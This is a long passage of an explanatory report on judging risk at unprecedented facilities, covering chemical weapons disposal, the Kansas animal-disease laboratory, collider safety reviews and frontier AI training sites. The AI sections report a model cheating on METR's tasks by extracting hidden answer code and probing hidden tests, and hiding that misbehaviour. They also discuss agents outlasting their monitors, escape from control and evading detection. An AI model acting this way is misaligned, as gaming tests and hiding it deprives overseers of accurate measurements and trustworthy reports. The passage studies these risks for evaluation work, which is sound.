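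### How operation compared with the assessment

The plant burned its first GB rocket on 22 August 1996, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. Fox 13's *Last chemical weapons destroyed at Deseret Chemical Depot* (2012) reported that it burned its last munitions in January 2012. By then it had destroyed about 13,600 tons of agent. The work took 15.4 years, more than twice the 7.1 years in the assessment.

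The delay matters because the assessment's main argument for disposal was that it would quickly end the danger from storage. The first campaign was supposed to take about nine months, but because of the PCB test, the plant was only resuming work on rockets more than two years after it opened. The estimate of worker deaths also depended on the schedule. At a constant yearly risk, 15.4 years would give 0.28 expected deaths instead of 0.13, though this is only a rough adjustment because the risk varied with the munitions. Reviewers should treat the operator's timetable as one of the assumptions in a risk assessment and calculate how the results change if the work takes twice as long.

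The accident estimates are much harder to check. If the true public risk from disposal had been 100 times the figure for the first campaign, or 0.006 expected deaths per year, there would still have been at least a 90% chance of no public deaths in 15.4 years. So a plant can run from opening to closure without harming its neighbours and still provide almost no evidence about whether its risk assessment was right.

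Operating experience later confirmed one warning from Johnston Island. In 151 days of tests there, chimney monitors sounded 55 alarms for agent, all of them false, and the Stockpile Committee warned that frequent false alarms could make operators complacent. In 2002 the National Academies described the tendency of staff to discount alarms as a persistent problem in the programme. The tests had revealed a weakness in how staff respond to alarms, an area of human behaviour that the 1996 assessment had barely modelled.

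### Dividing an AI training site into parts

Reviewers can treat a frontier AI training facility in the same way. The table sets out a first attempt.

| Part | Record to borrow | Why it should apply | What could stop it applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Outages and generator failures at other data centres | The equipment is much the same | Thousands of chips start and stop together, so demand can swing abruptly |
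| Cooling | Other data centres and liquid-cooled supercomputers | Heat behaves the same whatever the chips calculate | Denser racks leave less time to react when a pump fails |
| Fire | Fires in data centres and battery rooms, and the codes based on them | The materials and causes are similar | The site uses a new type of battery or far more of them |
| Information security | Past thefts and break-ins, and established security standards | Human attackers can use the same methods here | An AI agent may already be inside the network with valid passwords |
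| Behaviour of the new model | Earlier and smaller models | The developer built and trained them in a similar way | The new model has different abilities, incentives or access |
| Interactions between parts | Very little | – | – |

The first three rows need ordinary specialists and an ordinary review. Information security is only partly familiar. Its standards cover dishonest employees as well as outside attackers, so they offer some guidance on an AI agent that misuses its access. But an AI agent, unlike an employee, can run as a thousand copies.

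The last row is likely to get less attention than it should. For example, a power cut might shut down the computers that monitor AI agents while the agents keep working in a different building. The electrical engineer would see a brief outage with no damage, and the safety researchers might not know that their monitors shared a circuit. A developer can test for this with little effort by switching off the monitors during a harmless run and checking whether the agents stop.

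### When earlier models are a guide to the next one

METR was unusually clear about when it would judge a new model by its predecessors. It had concluded that further incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risk by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and escape control. It extended that conclusion to a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it saw no change important to those risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (what it can access and do). The successor's measured ability also fit the existing trend.

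Those are sensible conditions for any extrapolation of this kind. Reviewers should add that the new model must fall within the range the tests can measure, and that the conclusion covers only the dangers they considered. If a developer changes how it rewards a model during training, the earlier models become a weaker precedent even if the new one gets similar scores.

Extrapolation can also fail when the design has not changed. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row, and one mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Accuracy on single steps has improved only modestly, but the agent has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding. Reviewers should therefore extrapolate the ability that could cause harm rather than a convenient substitute.

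### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the yardstick

METR's main measure of AI agents is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a set of software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 tasks, the longest of which takes a person about a day.

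In June 2026, METR applied this test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to discover the hidden tests. METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored these attempts.

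| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several of the most informative long tasks |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Finding a loophole is a different skill from doing the work |

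METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, which is too wide for almost any decision. The test contained too few long tasks to measure a very capable model, and it relied on the model trying to do the work as instructed. Longer tasks would fix only the first problem.

METR still had to reach a judgement, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. That was reasonable, since a huge jump would probably have shown up in other tests too. But this evidence is weaker than a measurement, because some of it came from OpenAI, the operator, and the trend can't show whether this particular model had departed from it. METR's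 autumn estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic can't replace the missing figure because it measures something else.

METR took some reassurance about alignment from the cheating, because OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour, including attempts to conceal it, and had reported incidents to METR. This suggested that OpenAI's monitoring might also catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in recorded misbehaviour would therefore be ambiguous, whereas fewer leaks at an ammonia store are nearly always good news.

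Because a measure can fail, reviewers should settle the scoring rule before the test. Afterwards, they or the operator may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the most convenient answer. They should also calculate the result under every other defensible rule. If the decision depends on which rule they use, they should report that they have no usable measurement and treat the ability as unprecedented, even if the same test worked well on every earlier model.

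## Estimating probabilities without an accident record

Even after reviewers of a first-of-a-kind facility have borrowed every record they can, some failures usually remain whose frequency nobody has measured. Reviewers can still estimate these frequencies, but they have to state how much of each estimate comes from evidence and how much from opinion.

### What an empty record shows

Operators of new types of plant often point out that no such plant has had a serious accident. How much this shows depends on how many years such plants have run in total. If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of r per facility-year, the chance of seeing none in n facility-years is e^(−rn), which shrinks as r grows. An analyst can reject any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20, or about 3, and the upper bound on r is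 about 3/n.

Two hundred facility-years without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of 1.5% a year. A plant with that rate would have a 53% chance of at least one accident in 50 years. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, an industry would need about 30,000 accident-free facility-years, or 600 plants running for 50 years.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. It also holds only if every accident was noticed and the rate stays constant. These assumptions suit a new process badly, and its accident rate may well be highest in the first years.

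A Bayesian analyst supplements a short accident record with a prior, which states what she believed before seeing the record. One convenient prior for accident rates, a gamma distribution, works like an imaginary record of *a* accidents in *b* years. After *n* real years without an accident, her average estimate of the rate is *a*/(*b* + *n*). Suppose the propellant plant's designer starts with a prior equivalent to one accident in 10,000 years, and a worried neighbour starts with one equivalent to one accident in 20 years.

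| Real years without an accident | Designer's yearly rate | Neighbour's yearly rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,005 | 1 in 25 | 400 |
| 200 | 1 in 10,200 | 1 in 220 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,020 | 2 |

Both analysts have done the arithmetic correctly, but after five years their estimates still differ by a factor of 400 because neither has learned much from the plant. Priors that statisticians designed to be neutral also disagree. After one year without an accident, one common choice gives a rate of one accident a year and another gives half that. Reviewers who receive a Bayesian estimate for a new facility should ask the operator to repeat the calculation with a sceptic's prior. If the estimate changes a lot, it mostly reflects what the analyst already believed.

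### Event trees and safeguards that fail together

When an accident requires several failures, a quantitative risk assessment multiplies their probabilities, and an event tree shows this calculation branch by branch. The tree starts with a fault and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works or fails.

Suppose the propellant plant's cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An automatic cut-off should then stop the flow of oxidiser. If it doesn't, an emergency valve should drop the batch into water. Each safeguard fails once in 100 times. (The figures are invented.) The table gives the yearly frequency of each outcome, first if the safeguards fail independently, and then if the valve fails 30% of the time when the cut-off has failed.

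| Outcome after the cooling fails | Independent safeguards | Dependent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off works | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Cut-off fails, valve works | 0.00099 | 0.0007 |
| Both fail and the vessel explodes | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 0.0003 (about 1 in 3,300) |

The explosion has become thirty times more likely. Yet the valve could still fail only once in 100 times overall, because the cut-off rarely fails first. An operator who tested each safeguard separately would get the same reassuring results in both cases.

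Both safeguards might fail together because they share a power supply, as in the earlier fault tree, or because a technician made the same mistake on both. Engineers often allow for such causes by assuming that a fixed fraction of one safeguard's failures also disable the other. Even if that fraction is only 5%, the explosion is about six times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Engineers can get the fraction from maintenance records for familiar equipment, but somebody has to judge it for a new combination.

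Assuming independence also makes it easy to calculate a very small probability by adding safeguards. A third safeguard that fails once in 100 times would lower the calculated probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, even if the same fault could disable all three. When reviewers see a very small probability, they should first find out which events' probabilities the analyst multiplied and why those events should be independent.

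### Asking experts and scoring their answers

Some branches of the tree will have no data, so the analyst has to ask experts. The simplest method is to have them discuss the probability until they agree, but the most senior or most talkative person may decide the number. Structured expert judgement replaces the discussion with a formal procedure for obtaining and combining their estimates.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out one of the best-known procedures in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). He called it the classical model because it tests experts much as classical statistics tests hypotheses. The experts answer the questions that matter and about ten or more test questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. At the propellant plant, a test question might ask how many of 500 seals leaked during another factory's first year. Each expert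 answers every question with a median and two bounds, judging that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below the lower bound and only a 5% chance of exceeding the upper one.

The analyst then computes two scores. The first, calibration, measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. With 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below the expert's low figure, nine between the low figure and the median, nine between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure. Cooke compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) by calculating 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions. He converts the result to a probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly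 by chance.

Information measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with an even spread over an interval wide enough to hold every expert's answers. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The two experts in this table are invented, but their calibration scores are calculated from the formula.

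| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, with wide ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Confident, with narrow ranges | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.00035 |

The confident expert gives far more precise estimates but gets less than a thousandth of the weight, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using the weights. If an expert with a weight of 75% estimates a 20% chance that some failure happens more than once in 1,000 years, and another with a weight of 25% estimates a 2% chance, the combined estimate is 15.5%.

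Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's method with giving every expert the same weight in 33 professional studies. Cooke's method did better in 32 of them on the test questions used to set the weights, but a method should do well on the data used to tune it. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Cooke's method still scored higher in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information, because its ranges were much narrower, though its calibration was somewhat worse.

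Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, had earlier raised the problem of tuning in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed test questions one at a time, predicted each from the others, and found no statistically significant advantage for Cooke's weights in 14 studies. Cooke's defenders reply that this check was biased against the method because removing a question favours the experts who answered it badly. The later results support them on balance, but someone who worries more about ranges being too narrow than too wide could reasonably prefer equal weights.

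Test questions used to weight experts' estimates are less likely to be relevant when a facility has no precedent. An expert who is well calibrated about leaking seals may be badly calibrated about a reaction nobody has run, and no one can check this until the reaction has a record. Weights also can't correct an error that all the experts share. Scoring experts is still better than an unscored discussion, because it can expose those whose confidence is unjustified. Reviewers should also ask for the equally weighted result and each expert's own figures. Knowing that the experts differ by a factor of 1,000 is more useful to a decision-maker than knowing their average.

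### Expert estimates of AI risk

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied much the same approach to AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each for a particular kind of attacker and target, and divided every attack into steps. For each model they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage they do.

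No record connects these quantities to an AI model's abilities, so the researchers asked human experts to estimate how much a model would help an attacker, given its scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave their estimates in rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The researchers also asked language models to act as experts, which let them fill in many more estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew a value from each estimated range and combined the values into a distribution of possible harms. The results indicated that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and wider in reach, in different ways in different models.

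In an invented example, 1,000 criminals each make two attempts a year, succeed 3% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success, so the yearly harm is $3 million. If AI raises the number of criminals, the attempts per criminal and the success rate by a fifth each, the harm rises by 73%, to about $5.2 million. Errors in these estimates multiply in the same way. The simulated experts are the weakest part of the design, because copies of a language model share their training and their answers can't count as separate opinions.

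In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models.

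Nobody can check a yearly chance of 0.3% within a useful time. But the participants had also predicted when AI would match the virologists, and most said after 2030. The institute and the biology evaluator SecureBio then found that an OpenAI model had apparently already done so in 2025. This served as a test question, and most of the experts got it wrong. One question isn't enough to set weights by, but it is a good reason to widen the ranges around their other answers.

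Both projects concern what people might do with a finished model. Reviewers of a frontier AI training facility could use the same methods, but they would need new estimates for accidents that begin within the developer's own operations.

### Why Congress held back the money in Kansas

The US government produced two risk assessments within two years for its animal disease laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas. Their estimates of how often foot-and-mouth virus would escape differed by a factor of about 1,000.

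The disease affects cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. According to *Biological Research* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, nearly 100% of exposed animals become infected. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) reports that the United States has had no outbreak since 1929, and that since 1937 the law has kept live virus off the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture permits it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose the Kansas site in January 2009 to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. About a tenth of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of the new site.

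The new laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, would also study infected livestock at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level. Only three other places in the world had laboratories built for that, and the one in Germany was still in pre-opening checks in 2012. The National Academies committee that reviewed the first assessment called the plan "a new and unprecedented area" of laboratory work because of its mainland location, its scale and the range of diseases.

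GAO had doubts about the analysis behind the choice of site. Congress therefore required DHS to assess the risk of the laboratory at that site and had the Academies evaluate the assessment. Congress barred DHS from committing construction money until the evaluation was complete.

### The 2010 assessment: nearly 70% over 50 years

DHS concluded in 2010 that the laboratory would add "extremely low risk" compared with the danger of foot-and-mouth disease arriving from abroad. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* rejects that comparison because DHS had never estimated the danger from abroad. DHS's own figures, which it had not added up over the laboratory's 50-year life, implied a nearly 70% chance that an escape would infect animals outside during that time, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. At a constant rate, that is about one such escape every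 42 years.

The committee thought the true risk and cost could well be higher still, for several reasons:

- DHS's analysts had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, which throws virus into the air. In these laboratories the room itself is the main barrier, so the spray would put an exceptional load on the air filters.
- They had ignored the veterinary clinics next door, where sick and susceptible animals come and go, and the staff who would move between the laboratory and other university buildings.
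- They had set an arbitrary threshold for the dose that causes infection and had not allowed for uncertainty in it.
- Their model of an outbreak covered only seven states and only cattle and pigs. It also assumed that officials could find and cull between 120 and 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe.
- The design omitted the backup air filters that federal guidance strongly recommends, to save money and for practical reasons.

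The committee agreed with DHS that human error would be the most likely cause of an escape, and that the virus would most likely leave on a contaminated object such as clothing. It also noted that analysts had some evidence to work from, since the virus had escaped from a British laboratory in 2007 and other countries had studied their outbreaks closely. It found that the assessment reached many legitimate conclusions but was "not entirely adequate or valid".

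### The 2012 assessment: 0.11% over 50 years

Congress blocked the construction money again in 2011. The new law required DHS to finish half of the design and produce a revised assessment that corrected the earlier faults. DHS also had to calculate the overall risk of a foot-and-mouth escape over 50 years and pay for another evaluation by the Academies.

DHS delivered three volumes in February 2012. Its analysts had built event trees for 142 events that could release the virus. For each safeguard, they estimated the chance that it would fail and how much virus would get past it. The results were very different from those of 2010.

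| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent yearly rate | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| What the figure counts | Escapes that infect animals outside | Accidental releases |
| Main causes | Contaminated objects and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Committee's verdict | "Not entirely adequate or valid" | "Technically inadequate in critical respects" |

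A release need not infect anything, so figures that counted the same thing would probably be even further apart.

According to the National Research Council, the second committee found the new assessment a substantial improvement because its methods were more conventional and it was easier to follow. The design had also advanced, which might explain some of the fall. But the committee thought the analysts had used mostly overoptimistic numbers in a respectable method.

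A calculation supports the committee's suspicion. DHS estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than the laboratory's daily operations. If the total risk is 1 in 46,000 a year, daily operations account for only about 1 in a million. Workers would therefore handle infected cattle, wash pens, change filters and carry out waste for an average of a million years between accidental releases. The committee remarked that such tiny risks were inconsistent with most modern, complex industrial systems. Demonstrating even the overall figure of 1 in 46,000 from an operating record would take about 138,000 years without a release.

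One cause of the low figure was that DHS's analysts, according to the National Research Council, treated all events as independent, although one failure could make another more likely. At a briefing described in KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment*, the committee's chair, Gregory Baecher, compared this to the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which a single tsunami disabled several backup systems. He thought the mistake could have made the estimate too low by many factors of ten.

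The analysts also assumed, in at least one pathway, that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people at similar facilities. They gave little reason for this, although the 2010 assessment had named human error as the most likely cause of an escape.

The treatment of respirators shows how such guesses got into the tree. Workers without respirators had contributed about half of the 70% in 2010, and the 2012 assessment assumed that workers would always wear them. The National Research Council suspected that the 2010 result had prompted this new rule, which was contrary to practice at foot-and-mouth laboratories worldwide. The analysts then assumed that respirators would fail 2.5% of the time, citing a study of workers after Hurricane Katrina that had found a failure rate of around 75%. Even perfect respirators would have lowered the 2010 figure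 only to between 35% and 45%, so most of the drop between the two assessments must have come from other changes.

For spills and similar accidents, the analysts used a virus concentration that the committee judged at least 100 times too low for the most common daily procedure, partly because they relied on a 1966 paper about growing the virus. They had described their values as conservative. An error of that size matters more in an event tree than it would alone, because an event tree multiplies its numbers together. If three of the numbers are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low, even though none of the three looks outrageous.

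The committee thought some of DHS's errors had led it to overestimate the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. Its analysts had based the earthquake hazard on slow ground shaking, which is relevant to tall buildings, and this made the hazard seem perhaps 20 times too likely for a low building. They also took too little account of the building's strength and assumed that winds above a certain speed would release all the available virus. The assessment therefore probably ranked the causes of a release in the wrong order. A manager who relied on it might have spent money on stronger walls when training or maintenance would have done more good.

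The analysts also assumed that equipment either works perfectly or fails completely, which left out cases such as a filter slowly losing efficiency. They omitted power failures and some leaks outside the containment area. They barely tested how other assumptions would change the result, so readers could not tell whether 0.11% might really be 1% or 20%. The committee called this "a false sense of precision".

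For level 4 work, the analysts considered only the extra danger of handling large animals. The committee objected that this treated everything else in the level 4 suite as free of risk.

### What the committees would not say

Neither committee estimated a probability itself or judged whether the laboratory was safe, because their instructions covered only the assessment. The second committee also declined to judge whether Kansas was the right place for the laboratory. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*, its members read the design documents but were not asked to judge the engineering. They said the plans appeared sound and warned readers not to conclude from a flawed assessment that the building itself was flawed. Both assessments left out terrorism and other deliberate acts.

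Baecher told reporters that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable. He was right, but policymakers had one estimate of 70%, which reviewers thought might be too low, another of 0.11%, which reviewers thought was too low, and nothing to narrow the gap. A committee in that position could at least correct two or three of the worst inputs and recalculate the operator's figure. This would show the decision-maker whether the reviewers' objections change the answer by a factor of two or of 1,000, though it would not be an independent assessment and would still share the faults of the operator's model.

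### What the government did next

DHS had responded to the 2010 committee by redoing the assessment and changing the design, which by 2012 included a section hardened against winds of up to 228 miles an hour. It answered the 2012 committee's written questions during the review. But that committee's verdict did not stop the project. The second block on the money was due to end when the evaluation was complete, whatever its conclusions. The law also required DHS to correct the faults found in 2010, and the 2012 committee found that it had dealt with many but not all. DHS broke ground on the laboratory's utility plant in 2013 and on the laboratory itself in 2015.

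The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) reports that DHS declared the $1.25 billion building complete in May 2022 and transferred it to USDA in February 2024. USDA knew that the laboratory needed work but not how much. An outside review in October 2023 had found no major fault in the design or construction. But when the reviewers checked the records of the tests meant to prove that the systems worked, they classed five items as failures, 117 as inconclusive and 57 as missing.

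By September 2025, a contractor's list contained 16 problems serious enough to make the laboratory fail its federal inspection, including faults in room seals, air supply and air pressure. Many problems on the wider list occurred in hundreds of places. USDA had also found that the pens gave staff nowhere to keep the animals during cleaning, a fault it has since fixed. The 2010 committee had criticised DHS for leaving pen cleaning out of the risk assessment, and cleaning seems to have received too little thought in the building's design as well.

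These defects are relevant to the 2012 committee's warning that a risk assessment applies only if the facility matches its assumptions. When an event tree gives a room seal a small chance of failure, that figure is for a seal that has been installed and tested properly. Because inspectors found them before any dangerous virus arrived, the defects don't show that either probability was wrong.

USDA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations. It planned to submit its evidence for level 3 work, which includes foot-and-mouth disease, in November 2026 and expected approval in spring 2027. It had set no date for level 4. In July 2026 the laboratory was working only at the two lowest levels, so it had no record of its own in handling foot-and-mouth virus.

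## Allowing for error in the analysis itself

Reviewers of the Kansas laboratory's second risk assessment distrusted its risk estimate because they found mistakes in the analysis. Even if they had found none, they should have doubted a very small probability, because careful people also overlook mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to quantify that doubt.

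### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the accident, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The operator's figure is P(X|A), the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), which also allows for a flaw:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the operator of the propellant plant puts the chance of a catastrophic explosion at 1 in a billion. The reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operator's argument has a serious flaw, and that the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The first half of the formula gives about 1 in a billion. The second half gives 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the operator's figure.

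Nearly all of that total comes from the possible flaw in the analysis. The operator could refine the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, and the total would hardly change. Even a proof that the accident is impossible would reduce only the first part of the total to zero, leaving the part that comes from a possible flaw.

A claimed risk of 1 in a billion is adjusted only upwards because almost any other value is higher, although the operator could also have overestimated the risk. The adjustment matters much less for ordinary risks. With the same two inputs, a claimed risk of 1 in 100 would stay at about 1 in 100.

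### How often arguments are flawed

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail:

- Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.
- In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
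- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

As an invented example, reviewers who are 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure that the model fits it and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 98% sure of the whole analysis. That leaves about a 1 in 50 chance of a flaw, which is more than most people would guess from the three figures.

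Published error rates offer a rough check. Medical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. Physicists may well be more careful, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are so by many orders of magnitude.

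Reviewers can also estimate how many errors an argument contains by checking part of it. If they recheck 20 of its 100 calculations and find one mistake, they should expect about four more in the other 80. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

### What to do with inputs that are guesses

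Critics may object that the formula replaces a careful calculation with two guesses. However, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on catastrophic risk from AI, argues that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements. They can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the choices. Leaving out the second half of the formula is also a guess, because it means assuming that the argument can't be wrong.

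Still, the objection has some force, because the risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is especially hard to estimate. Two sensible people could differ about it by a factor of a million. One approach is to imagine that nobody had written the argument. For the propellant plant, reviewers would then use something like the accident rate at explosives factories. For a danger with no plausible mechanism, such as the world ending because somebody drops a pencil, they would have no reason to think dropping it riskier than holding on to it. Ord and colleagues give roughly this answer to the complaint that their method would prohibit everything.

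Reviewers can often work backwards from the acceptable risk instead of estimating the risk if the analysis is flawed. If the decision-maker will accept a risk of 1 in 10 million and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the risk if the analysis is flawed has to be below 1 in 10,000. The reviewers can then debate whether it is above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

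Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. In their example, their reasoning raises a claimed risk of 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that this reasoning is wrong and the original claim should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about 1 in 10 million.

### The fears at Brookhaven

Particle colliders are an extreme case of this problem, because the feared harm is total and the calculated probabilities are tiny. In 1999 Brookhaven was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC might create black holes, then mentioned another speculative possibility, strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press reported it. The laboratory's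 director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three fears:

- A black hole might form and swallow the matter around it.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
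- A strangelet, a lump of hypothetical matter rich in particles called strange quarks, might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

The committee quickly dismissed black holes. Even on generous assumptions, a RHIC collision would reach only about 10⁻²² of the concentration of mass that a black hole needs. The committee spent longer on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, because physicists understood them less well. Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, the small lumps lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and they carried a negative charge, so that they attracted nuclei. The committee thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, the chance of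 producing a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

Nobody can be that sure of a theory of nuclear matter. The committee said the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves, but it also looked for evidence that depended on them less.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including some heavy nuclei, and they strike the Moon's surface directly because it has no atmosphere. Busza and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there in five billion years, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years of RHIC. If RHIC were likely to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10¹⁷ on the Moon. The Moon's survival is therefore evidence that RHIC is unlikely to make one.

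The comparison is imperfect because cosmic rays strike nuclei at rest in the Moon, while RHIC's beams meet head-on. When a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides forward, but when two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, it stays roughly where they met. Similarly, a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly off at high speed and probably break up as it hit other nuclei, while one made at RHIC could emerge slowly enough to survive. If strangelets always moved with the wreckage like this, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC was safe. The committee called this assumption bizarre but could not rule it out by observation.

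Three physicists at CERN, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, tried to close the gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. But a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth and still decay before any star swept it up. In their conclusions, the physicists gave a different hypothesis that would defeat their argument. If strange matter stopped growing at about the mass of the Earth, a star could contain a core of it and still look normal. They thought this very unlikely. As they remarked, somebody can always invent such a hypothesis, but a reviewer still has to judge how contrived it is.

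In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler problem. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by using when the Earth formed, since observers in a universe full of such disasters would probably live on planets that formed early. The corrected risk was below 10⁻¹² a year. The conclusion of the original safety reports still held, but the experts who wrote and read them had missed a real flaw.

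### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, examined the evidence from cosmic rays rather than the theory in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), and asked whether that evidence was as reassuring as claimed. He multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion. The table applies his method to the limits in the committee's revised report and the one from CERN.

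| Evidence and assumption | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron striking iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold striking iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron striking iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold striking iron, at RHIC's energies | No useful limit | – |
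| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

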